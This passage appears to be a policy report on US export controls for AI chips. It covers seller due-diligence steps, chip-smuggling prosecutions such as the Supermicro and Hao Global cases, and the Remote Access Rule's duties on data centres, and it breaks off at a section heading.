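The seller lists the purchaser, the payer, the freight forwarder, each recipient, the end user and the operator of the building where the servers will run. It then finds the headquarters and ultimate parent of each. The payer matters because, according to Holland & Knight, BIS considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company that buys them directly or indirectly, even if someone else will use them. The seller also has to check for other arms-embargoed countries, which include Cambodia, Lebanon and Nicaragua, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

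The buyer's declaration is the cheapest evidence of ownership, and if it is false, prosecutors can use it against the buyer. Registry extracts are more independent but can't show whether the registered owner is a nominee. For a large order, the seller can hire a local investigator to find out who actually runs the company. A declaration may be enough from a listed company whose ownership is public, but not from a new private one.

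Joint ventures are harder to check. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* points out that the May 2026 guidance did not settle whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. If a Chinese group and a Thai group each own half of the buyer, the cautious choice is to treat both as parents and apply for a licence.

#### 2. Classify the goods and record serial numbers

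The seller can copy the classification from the manufacturer, which is quick and usually correct, or recalculate it from the specifications, which takes slightly longer but can expose an invoice that describes an AI server as an ordinary one. The seller then uses the classification and destination to check whether the shipment needs a licence. Besides the five countries added in November, Holland & Knight mention the United Arab Emirates, where only deals between certain pre-approved parties are exempt.

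Serial numbers identify the machines in the shipment. Each server's number is on its case, so it is easy to record. But a smuggler can remove the accelerators and leave the case in the rack, so for a large order the seller should also record each accelerator's number, which software can read. The seller can't rely on BIS's monthly reports for serial numbers, because National Law Review's list of the reports' contents doesn't include them.

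#### 3. Collect the papers

BIS suggests asking for the customer's line of business, its role in the deal, its planned use of the chips, and the delivery and installation addresses. A new customer should supply its business licence, and a reseller should name the next buyer. A cloud provider should attest that it is not giving D:5 or Macau companies access to the chips to train AI models. The customer also promises to follow the EAR and to pass the same requirements on to its own customers.

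A standard form is quick and makes buyers easy to compare, but the buyer supplies all the information in it. The seller can also request papers that other people produced for their own purposes, such as a lease, an electricity contract or an insurance policy for the servers. These take longer to obtain, but a landlord, power company or insurer can contradict a false one. It makes sense to require the form from every buyer, and the other papers from new buyers and for large orders.

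#### 4. Confirm them with the issuers

Staff should look up the issuer's contact details themselves, because a forger can put an accomplice's phone number on a letterhead. Confirming every paper would be slow, and a random sample could miss a forged one. The seller should at least confirm the papers its decision depends on, which usually concern ownership, payment, the right to use the building and the power supply.

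A seller that decides to inspect the building can send its own staff or an auditor. Its engineers know what a working AI data centre looks like and cost less to send. An auditor is less likely to overlook problems to save a sale, although the seller still chooses and pays the auditor.

#### 5. Assess the risk

A scoring system gives points for each warning sign and sends high-scoring orders for review. It treats customers consistently and leaves a record that an official can check, but a buyer with several reassuring documents may get a low score despite having nowhere to put the servers. An experienced reviewer is more likely to notice inconsistent facts, although another reviewer might reach a different conclusion.

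A seller can use the score to decide how closely to check a shipment, and also set rules that apply whatever the score. For example, it could refuse to ship until it knows the installation address and the ultimate parent company. Morrison Foerster also advises looking for requests to relabel or repackage goods, unusual storage arrangements, and routes through common transhipment hubs.

#### 6. Resolve the red flags or refuse

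To resolve a red flag, the seller needs evidence that explains it. If the buyer has a virtual office, a confirmed lease on server space elsewhere may explain why it doesn't need a physical one, but another signed promise from the buyer would not.

The seller can wait for better evidence, ask BIS for a licence, or refuse the order. Waiting keeps an honest customer but ties up stock. BIS may know about similar orders from other sellers, though its review takes time. Refusing protects the seller, but the buyer may try a less careful competitor. The seller should not send a small first batch as a test, because it must resolve the flag before shipping anything.

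#### 7. Write terms on resale and inspection

Morrison Foerster recommends that contracts include audit rights, conditions for suspending or ending the arrangement, and a duty to cooperate with end-use checks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts for computing capacity may not give suppliers the information or protection they now need.

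The seller can prohibit resale or require the buyer to ask permission first. A prohibition is simple, but it makes the servers less useful as security for a loan and leaves an honest company no lawful way to sell old equipment. If the seller requires permission, it learns who will own the servers next, but it also has to check that company. Neither term helps much against a short-lived company, so the seller could also hold a deposit, much like an importer's bond.

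#### 8. Check after delivery

National Law Review suggests that suppliers make sure they can detect changes in how a data centre uses the chips after delivery. A signed receipt is easy to get but shows only that someone accepted the crates. Photographs of the serial numbers in the racks are better, although a buyer can take them the day before moving the servers. A visit is more reliable, especially if unannounced and some months after installation. The seller's repair staff may also notice signs that servers have been moved. If a customer in Shenzhen asks for parts for a server sold to Manila, the seller should investigate before accepting another order from the Manila buyer.

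#### 9. Keep the records

BIS's *§ 762.6 Period of retention* sets a five-year retention period that starts from the latest of several events, including the export, any known reexport, transfer or diversion, and the end of the transaction. A seller that ships a server in December 2026 and learns of a March 2029 resale must keep the file until at least March 2034.

Keeping only the required papers is cheaper and exposes less confidential information if someone steals the files. But a seller that also keeps details of refused orders can recognise the same telephone number or payer when a supposedly different company applies. Old files can also matter because, Holland & Knight report, BIS wants companies that broke its 2023 rule, as it now interprets that rule, to disclose the violations voluntarily.

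#### How an official should judge the file

An official should repeat some of the checks instead of counting the documents. For each important fact, the file should show who supplied the evidence, who confirmed it and when. If the seller obtained the evidence only after shipment, it checked too late. The official can pick a few red flags and read how staff resolved them. The official should also ask for records of orders the seller refused, since a seller with hundreds of new customers and no refusals may be approving everyone.

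### An order for 512 accelerators

Suppose a company in the Philippines, formed in June 2026, orders 64 servers in December, each with eight H100s. At $300,000 a server, the order is worth $19.2 million. Exports to the Philippines do not automatically need a licence, so the seller may ship without one if the buyer is not a D:5 or Macau company and the seller has no knowledge of a prohibited use.

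The buyer completes every form. It names a Singaporean holding company as its owner and says it will rent computing power to local banks. Its data centre signs the attestation that BIS recommends.

| Question | What the forms show | What the seller finds by checking |
|---|---|---|
| Is the company genuine? | A valid registration certificate | It is six months old and uses a virtual office |
| Who owns it? | A Singaporean holding company | The shareholder is a nominee, and the buyer won't name the real owner |
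| Who is paying? | The deposit has arrived | It came from a Hong Kong trader that appears nowhere in the file |
| Where will the servers run? | A named data centre | The buyer has rented one rack there |
| Is there enough power? | A signed attestation | The buyer has 40 kilowatts but needs about 640 |
| Who will use them? | Local banks | The buyer can't name one |

This order passes a form-filling check because every document is present and signed. It fails the substantive check on the power supply alone, because 40 kilowatts would run only four of the 64 servers the buyer has ordered.

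BIS recommends an attestation from the data centre that the end user may operate at the site and that the site can run the *type* of server in the order. The data centre could truthfully attest to both here, but neither statement covers the number of servers. A better form would ask how many kilowatts and racks the buyer has reserved, and until what date.

The buyer explains that it will rent more space in January and that the Hong Kong company is an investor. Both claims are new, so the seller asks for a signed contract for the extra space, confirmation from the data centre, and proof of who owns both companies. An honest start-up should already have much of this, because it would need the power in place before the servers arrived. If the buyer can't supply this evidence, the seller should refuse the order.

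The seller still needs a licence if the hidden owner is Chinese, even though the order's aggregate TPP of about 8.1 million is below the Remote Access Rule's threshold of 12 million.

A smuggler with more money could pass even this check by renting the power. At an illustrative $150 per kilowatt a month, 640 kilowatts would cost about $96,000 a month, or 0.5% of the price of the servers. Only a check after delivery could then reveal the diversion.

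### What a paper check is worth

How much a check reduces diversion depends on how many smugglers it catches, how many honest buyers it wrongly flags, and how common smuggling is among orders. Nobody has good figures for any of these, so the figures below are illustrative.

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 orders are diversions. A fairly good check flags 60% of the diversions and 5% of the 970 legitimate orders. It catches 18 diversions, misses 12 and wrongly flags about 49 orders. A weak check catches only 20% of the diversions and wrongly flags as many orders as the better check.

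| Illustrative result | Catches 60% | Catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Diversions caught | 18 | 6 |
| Diversions missed | 12 | 24 |
| Honest orders flagged | 49 | 49 |
| Share of flagged orders that are diversions | 27% | 11% |
| Share of cleared orders that are diversions | 1.3% | 2.5% |

With the better check, nearly three-quarters of the flagged buyers are honest, mostly because honest orders are so common that even the 5% that are wrongly flagged outnumber the diversions caught. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate a buyer, but weak grounds for an accusation.

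The last row shows how much a clearance lowers the chance that an order is a diversion. Before any check, 3% of orders were diversions. The better check lowers that to about 1.3% of cleared orders (12 out of about 933). The weak check lowers it only to 2.5%, so an order it clears is almost as likely to be a diversion as an unchecked one.

An official who saw only the seller's statistics couldn't easily tell these two checks apart, because one flags about 67 orders, the other flags about 55, and both produce plenty of paperwork. To find out how many diversions a seller misses, someone has to make site visits for a random sample of the orders it cleared, or send it fake orders as a test.

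The percentages would also fall over time. Once smugglers learn which papers a seller wants, they can prepare them in advance, so a check that once caught 60% will catch fewer.

### Costs and objections

Holland & Knight calls the Remote Access Rule a "significant new compliance burden" for companies throughout the supply chain. If we assume for illustration that investigating a suspicious order, including a site visit, costs $20,000, then investigating the 67 orders flagged by the better check would cost about $1.3 million. That is about $74,000 for each diversion caught, which is very little compared with a $19.2 million order.

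For orders of that size, the seller could visit every new buyer for about 0.1% of the price instead of relying on red flags in the paperwork. The same visit would cost almost 7% of the price of a single $300,000 server, so the seller will have to rely more on paperwork for small orders. Smugglers could exploit this by splitting one large order among many companies, so the seller needs to compare payers, addresses and telephone numbers across its small orders.

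Delay is a more serious problem for honest buyers, particularly new ones. A young cloud company can lose a customer while it waits for a seller to confirm its lease. The seller can shorten the wait by publishing a list of the evidence it requires, but this also helps smugglers prepare. This is less of a problem for evidence such as a power contract, which is expensive for a smuggler to obtain even with advance notice.

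Chip companies also worry about foreign competition. In comments on the January 2025 foundry rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) complained that other governments were negotiating better market access for their companies while the United States had not. Extra checks could add to that disadvantage if buyers turned to sellers that asked fewer questions. The risk is limited for Nvidia's chips because American export law also binds foreign resellers, but a buyer willing to use Chinese chips could still avoid the checks.

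Confidentiality is a harder problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects suppliers to need more information about their customers' customers, but a cloud company may not want to give its client list to a server maker that also supplies its rivals. An independent auditor could inspect the list and report only whether it includes any D:5 or Macau companies. This would keep the clients' names from the seller, but the seller would have to trust the auditor, and BIS might still want to see the underlying records.

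Companies can also reasonably object that they don't know when they have done enough. Morrison Foerster advises that no single measure is always sufficient, and that lacking any particular one doesn't necessarily make a company's diligence inadequate. That flexibility is useful to a large company with lawyers. A small reseller might prefer a short list of compulsory checks, which officials could enforce more easily than a general duty to be careful. But if the list required only signed forms, the reseller could complete it and still ship the 512 accelerators.

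Some members of Congress want to rely less on sellers by requiring security features in the chips themselves. SIA (2026) supports complying with export controls but opposes their bill, the Chip Security Act, because it considers the proposed features costly and unproven. If Congress accepts that objection, detecting diversion will remain largely the job of sellers and inspectors.

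## How false or outdated papers got past the checks

US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to a November 2026 government statement that Outlook India reported. The court records show what sellers had on file while the chips were on their way to China. Much of the story is still unproven, because an indictment or a criminal complaint is only an accusation, and a guilty plea convicts only the person who makes it.

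### Operation Gatekeeper

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* made Operation Gatekeeper public in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the court documents, between October 2024 and May 2025 Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified the shipping papers, misdescribing the goods and the recipients.

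Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that in November 2024 Hsu inspected a batch of chips in North Carolina and then described them in the paperwork as "Computer Servers". The chips went to Singapore and then, without a licence, to Hong Kong. Other false descriptions included "adapter modules" and "adapter cards", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

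Hao Global was formed in 2014, so a seller screening for companies formed after the chip controls began would not have flagged it. But it had done no business until October 2024 and operated from a vacant office suite. The US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, called it a shell company with almost no assets. A visit or a look at its accounts should have raised doubts about an order worth tens of millions of dollars.

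The source of the money was harder to see. According to court documents described by The Wire China, a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 chips. Because the deposit came from its own customer, as it would in an honest sale, Lenovo would have needed Hao Global's bank statements to find the earlier transfer. In all, the scheme received more than $50 million from China. In its announcement, the Justice Department accuses no supplier of wrongdoing.

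Commerce Department agents stopped one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta in February 2025. It probably contained 256 chips, since the first instalment of the Lenovo order was 32 baseboards with eight chips on each. Covering Katy News reported only 32 chips. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of chips reached China, and Ganjei said the authorities had kept roughly another $100 million from leaving. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, with a maximum of ten years in prison.

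Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, whose cases rest on allegations. According to the complaint against Gong, straw buyers claimed the chips were for American customers or for countries where exports needed no licence. Workers allegedly relabelled the chips with an invented brand, and the export papers listed them as generic computer parts. An undercover agent watched the relabelling in a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Yuan allegedly told inspectors working for a Hong Kong logistics firm not to mention China. A year after the arrests, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) still described the relabelling as an allegation.

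### The Supermicro servers

In the largest case, the customer placed real orders and paid for them. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian firm, which they call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The paperwork named Company-1 as the end user, but prosecutors allege that its executives and the three defendants knew many of the machines were for buyers in China. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker.

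As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked from inside Supermicro to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly helped to produce false leases to convince the compliance staff that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. He also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

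#### What happened to the 2,107 servers

In August 2025, in the first of two inspections four months apart, Supermicro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at Company-1, according to EconoTimes. At $300,000 each, that many real servers would have cost about $632 million. Prosecutors allege that the team counted non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. One of the auditors allegedly didn't see even the replicas in person. According to the indictment, as reported by KION, he was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the customer while Sun supplied photographs and videos.

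The US Commerce Department carried out the second inspection in December 2025. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker set out some of the same replicas and moved serial-number stickers onto them. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the customer's law firm. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not claim that it fooled anyone.

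Company auditors recorded 2,107 machines. No court has ruled on how many of those machines were replicas, though the Justice Department refers to "thousands" of them.

#### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty in late 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement, dated 12 November 2026, requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. The court is due to sentence him in September 2027.

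Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave his trial date as 2 November 2026, but EconoTimes reported in December that he is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that a smuggling scheme existed, but it does not prove what Liaw or Chang did.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which maintains that the defendants deceived it. But the company had some warning about its records. An internal review in 2024 found weaknesses in documentation and tracking, according to the National Law Review's *Super Micro's Export Control Issues* (2026). That review mainly concerned possible shipments to Russia and found no evidence that staff had knowingly evaded export controls.

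### Front companies and the Lui case

In a separate indictment in March 2026, prosecutors charged two Americans and a Chinese national with using a front company in Thailand to acquire controlled chips for China. *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, describes the case in one sentence and does not give the chips' value or explain how investigators discovered the scheme. The case is easy to confuse with the Supermicro case because Tom's Hardware reports that Company-1 was also based in Thailand.

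A front company may need little to pass as a buyer. Prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, allege that a firm called Janford Realtor posed as the buyer of graphics processors that were going to China. They told the court that the firm had never completed a property deal, EconoTimes reports. A seller who asked why an estate agent needed AI chips would have had good reason to stop the sale.

Greg Lui, who owns the California firm Earthmade Computer, faces charges in a smuggling case involving more than $300 million. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he and others gave American manufacturers false documents about where the servers were going. They say the servers went first to Malaysia and Singapore, at a time when exports there needed no licence, and then to China.

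In January 2024 Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*, and the machines traveled from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. A freight record of that journey would have been accurate, but a later email to a Malaysian official allegedly confirmed that all 27 had gone on to a buyer in China. Prosecutors also point to more than $176 million that Earthmade allegedly received from two Malaysian shipping companies in 2024. It would be unusual for shipping companies to pay for servers supposedly meant for other users.

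Prosecutors asked the court to hold Lui without bail as a flight risk, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. He is charged with conspiring to violate the export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money, and is presumed innocent.

### Megaspeed

No one has charged Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia servers. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, after its monitoring picked up signs of possible diversion, according to the joint statement reported by Business Today. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site end-use check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice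 Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

The order of events suggests that the government's request prompted the listing, rather than anything in Nvidia's own files, though that claim is not in the statement. The two departments have not announced what the inspectors found. Finding every server in its rack would be evidence against diversion on the day of the visit, but it would not show whether Megaspeed's Chinese tenants were allowed to use the chips, or whether servers had moved before or since.

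The investigation was still open in December 2026. Prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia, as a witness, not a suspect, for information about both Megaspeed and the Supermicro servers, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Supermicro says Megaspeed was never its customer.

Jensen Huang, who had by then returned as Nvidia's chief executive, appeared before members of Congress on 1 December. Lawmakers were also asking about his relationship with Alice Huang, which he has acknowledged. He said in prepared remarks that Nvidia had obeyed the export-control laws and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it *believed* was diverting them to China. This claim is narrower than it may sound, because under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of diversion. After the closed session, Brian Mast,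 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "wilful blindness". That was a politician's opinion, and no court or agency has made such a finding against Nvidia.

### Four kinds of failure

The papers in these cases failed in four ways, and more than one can occur in the same deal.

| Failure | Example | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real paper names a false buyer | Company-1's purchase orders | Evidence from outsiders about space, power and customers | A buyer with real premises and a hidden customer |
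| A false paper covers real goods | H100s and H200s described as "adapter cards" | Compare the exporter's description with the supplier's invoice | Crates that nobody opens |
| A later transfer overtakes a true paper | Lui's delivery to Kuala Lumpur | A new report at each sale or move | Owners who don't report |
| A paper covers a consignment but no particular chips | The count of 2,107 servers | List each accelerator's serial number | Numbers that nobody reads from the chips |

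Schemes with false buyers involve the most money. The Supermicro and Lui cases total more than $800 million, even if the Supermicro case is limited to the $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically trace to China in April and May 2025. That is about five times the amount in the Hsu case, which stands out for its false descriptions of the goods, although Hsu also misnamed the recipients. Most of these sums are allegations, and the schemes that investigators catch may not be typical.

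#### Real papers and false buyers

A purchase order from Company-1 was a real order from a real company. If Supermicro had phoned to confirm it, a Company-1 executive could have truthfully said that the company had placed it. Checking with the issuer helps only if the issuer is outside the scheme. For example, the landlord whose premises appeared in a false lease might have told Supermicro that no such lease existed.

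More detailed forms would help catch the crudest front companies. Janford Realtor, for example, would have struggled to describe its data centre, though a well-funded front could rent one to describe on the form.

#### False descriptions of real goods

This is the easiest failure to cure with better records. When Hsu bought chips from an American supplier, the supplier's invoice should have named the model. The false description appeared later, in the export papers. Customs officers could compare the two documents if they had both, but Hsu bought the chips inside the United States, and a domestic sale creates no export declaration. The government would have to collect records of large domestic sales of controlled chips, then look for buyers who had bought many but had declared no matching exports and had no data centre. An innocent reseller could look the same on paper, so investigators would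 still have to ask where the chips were.

#### Papers that go out of date

Even on a better form, a statement that is true today may be false next month. A law can require each owner to report a sale or move, which would keep the record current for honest companies, but a smuggler will leave the transfer out. The authorities can make an owner's silence easier to notice by requiring regular confirmation that the chips are still in place, but the owner could then send another false statement.

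Under the new US licence requirement for Malaysia, an official should see a false end-use statement before shipment and have a chance to refuse the licence. But an official who relies on the same leases and declarations as the seller may make the same mistake.

#### Papers that fit any similar crate

An invoice for 27 servers would match any 27 servers of the same model. This matters most if a smuggler diverts only part of a consignment. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers had entered China, according to EconoTimes. If the papers gave only a total, the owner could show an inspector the remaining 56 servers and 74 borrowed ones.

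Serial numbers close that gap only if inspectors read them from the chips themselves. Prosecutors allege that Sun moved the stickers from one object to another, so an inspector who read the labels could have ticked off every number on the list. An electronic check would have been harder to cheat, because a replica that doesn't work can't transmit a serial number.

### What digital and blockchain records could add

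A digital signature would let a seller check in seconds whether a document is genuine. The issuer uses a secret key to attach a code that depends on the document's exact contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the document and whether someone has altered it since. If BIS signed its licences this way, a distributor in Kuala Lumpur could detect a forged or edited copy without contacting the agency. The distributor would also need a live list of withdrawn licences, since a signature stays valid after BIS cancels the licence.

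Signed licences would not have stopped the schemes described above, which relied on false buyers, descriptions and leases rather than forged BIS licences. They should become more useful now that Malaysia and four other countries need licences.

A blockchain is a shared list of records, with copies held by many parties. Each block of entries includes a code calculated from the block before it, so if anyone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match, and the change can be found by comparing the other copies. A firm therefore couldn't backdate a sale undetected after an investigation began.

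A blockchain protects a record only after somebody enters it. Suppose Company-1 had recorded on a blockchain that it had received 2,107 servers and installed them in its own data centre. The signature would be valid and every copy of the record would match, but the servers could still be in China. Peru's timber permits had the same weakness, since loggers could enter trees that did not exist.

Shared digital records make it easier to compare claims. If two companies registered the same accelerator, or a repair shop in Shenzhen entered a serial number that belonged to a server in Manila, software could flag the conflict at once. It could also keep the running totals that investigators in the Lumber Liquidators case had to work out afterwards. A smuggler can still avoid creating a conflict by not registering the second sale.

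An ordinary database could do all of this if everyone trusts whoever runs it. A blockchain makes more sense if, say, the American and Malaysian governments each refuse to rely on a register that the other could edit. But its value depends on how many firms join. The shipping company Maersk and IBM closed TradeLens, their blockchain platform for shipping documents, in early 2023 because too much of the industry had stayed out. Chip smugglers have an even better reason to stay out, so a government would have to make registration compulsory. Its own database would then usually be simpler.

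### Papers as evidence

A paper that fails to stop a shipment can still help to convict the person who signed it. According to Covering Katy News, Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the products could not leave the United States without the proper licence, so he could hardly plead ignorance. His false descriptions also suggest that he knew the exports were illegal, since someone who believes an export is legal has little reason to call an H200 an adapter card. Such evidence can decide a case, because a criminal conviction under the export laws requires proof of a wilful violation.

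Investigators can also use ordinary business records to trace transactions. The deposit on the Lenovo order matched a transfer made two days earlier. In the Lui case, the purchase order states the number of servers, the price and the date, so prosecutors can link the later email about 27 servers to a particular sale. Neither the deposit nor the purchase order would have looked suspicious on its own.

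Even checks that failed produced evidence. If the allegations are true, the conspirators created false leases because the compliance staff had asked about space, and set out replicas because auditors were coming. Each check forced them to involve more people and leave more traces. The Commerce Department's visit in December 2025 gave Sun an occasion to make false statements to a federal officer, which prosecutors could charge without recovering the servers from China.

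A file can also protect a careless seller. According to The National Law Review, Supermicro's defence is that it didn't know about the scheme and reasonably believed its compliance programme was effective. That may well be true, but a seller that never wanted to know could make the same argument with the same signed forms, and an official would have to show that its staff ignored something in them.

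These cases relied on more than papers. Agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta, an undercover officer watched the relabelling in New Jersey, and cameras recorded the replicas. Documents helped show who was responsible once investigators had a reason to look. But a paper trail does not guarantee a conviction. In one of the five cases that EconoTimes reviewed, the judge excluded key evidence.

Prosecution is also slower than shipping. Agents stopped Hsu's shipment in Atlanta three months after his first chips had left for Singapore. The $510 million of Supermicro servers allegedly went to China in about three weeks, and the charges followed ten months later. Lui was arrested more than two and a half years after he ordered the 27 servers, long enough for a buyer to have trained several models on them.

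The threat of prison should still deter people like Hsu, who live in the United States and sign the forms themselves. It is weaker against a broker abroad, or against the buyer in China, whose name may not be on any of the papers. A legislature that wants papers mainly as evidence should therefore care who signs them. The signature of a named director with assets in the country is more useful to a prosecutor than a company stamp, because the court can punish the director if the statement is false.

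## Checking who uses rented computing power

A Chinese company that rents a server in Malaysia doesn't deal with a customs officer, freight forwarder or importer. A due-diligence duty copied from the timber laws would have applied only once, when someone imported the server, perhaps a year before the company rented it.

The importer could list its expected tenants in a statement, but the list would soon be out of date because a server can have a different user every day, or several at once. To control rental, a government has to impose a duty on whoever gives tenants access, and that duty has to last as long as the chips are running.

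### Two earlier attempts

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. The rule would have required providers and foreign resellers of their services to verify each customer's identity, find out who really owned the account, and record details such as payment methods and network addresses. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

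The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. The proposal covered only American providers and their resellers, so it would have missed much of the Southeast Asian trade anyway. For example, it would not have applied to a Malaysian company that bought its own Nvidia servers and rented them out.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to the trade-law blog CM Trade Law. The bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to goods and software covered by the EAR, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The EAR regulate exports, reexports and transfers, and it isn't clear that logging in from another country counts as any of these. The bill's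 supporters wanted to close that gap.

The bill had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Remote Access Rule without waiting for the bill. Unusually, its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as evidence that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

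### What § 744.24 covers

The rule uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order changed the government's term. Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people. In the rule, it means ordinary AI, and the rule did not change the technical limits for controlled chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

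The main provision on rental is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips or servers are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for D:5 or Macau companies. The section covers AI chips (3A090), computers that contain them (4A090), the related ".z" machines, and associated software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory (3A090.c).

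The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close American ally. None of the EAR's usual licence exceptions applies, and BIS decides applications case by case. BIS can also tell a company in writing that it needs a licence for a particular customer or destination.

A supplier can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product. Export law often disregards a small share of American parts in a foreign-made machine, but a supplier that knows of the prohibited use can't rely on that allowance here.

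#### New tenants and existing ones

Section 744.24 covers servers that are already in place because it treats a change to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer. WilmerHale notes that the requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

Under the rule, as quoted by Morrison Foerster, data centres that continue existing services without a licence after the 17 February 2027 deadline "face future export restrictions". According to WilmerHale, the rule does not specify which prohibition these licences would lift. The deadline's legal basis is therefore unclear, but an operator that wants to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips has good reason to meet it.

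#### The exclusion for recommender systems

The exemption for commercial recommender systems has no upper limit on computing power. The report to BIS must state who the customer is, how much TPP it receives and what checks the supplier carried out, according to Katten.

An online shop that uses 1,000 H100s to rank its search results could qualify for the exclusion, but would lose it by using some of the chips to write product descriptions. Katten also found that the document contradicts itself. The regulation excludes recommender systems, but a passage in BIS's introduction requires operators that serve them to have a licence after 90 days. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before they rely on it.

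#### Data centres in the United States

Section 744.24 does not cover a Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia. National Law Review (2026) explains that nobody has exported those chips, and that an in-country transfer must occur in a foreign country. Other American laws, such as sanctions, may still prevent the rental.

The gap is odd because a Chinese company with 800 H100s in Norway could bring the data centre under the rule. American authorities can at least inspect a building in Virginia and demand its records, and the 2024 proposal would have required the provider in that building to identify the tenant.

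American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt from § 744.24. An American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without the new country-based licence, but it needs a § 744.24 licence if it supplies too much computing power to Chinese tenants.

### The two-layer duty

A note in § 744.24 describes what BIS expects from a supplier that claims not to have known of a prohibited use. The supplier must obtain information about the data centre's own "know your customer" checks and be able to give it to BIS, so the server seller checks how well the data centre vetted its tenants.

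These checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people and companies in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule by renting through spin-offs.

A data centre might refuse to provide this information or be unable to. Under the regulation, either is "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the supplier resolves it before going ahead. Some lawyers call this a presumption and others a red flag because the wording includes both. BIS would normally have to show that the supplier was aware of a high probability of prohibited use, but here the supplier has to show why the missing information doesn't point to one.

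The duty gives BIS influence over companies it could not easily inspect. A Malaysian operator may ignore a letter from BIS, but it can't build a new AI data centre if the server makers refuse to supply it. That influence is weaker once the operator has all the chips it wants, because it might not order more for years. Until then, BIS depends on the operator to apply for a licence when its tenants change.

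In some cases the supplier also has to consider the tenant's customers. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that the control also applies if a tenant from outside the D:5 countries trains or helps train models for a D:5 company, or provides models to one. Suppose a Dutch firm rents 1,000 H100s in Norway, trains a model for itself and licenses it to a bank in Beijing. The licence deal could bring the rental under the rule, although no Chinese company ever used the chips. The data centre would have to ask the tenant about its customers, and the server seller would have to rely on what the tenant told the data centre.

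### The threshold in chips and racks

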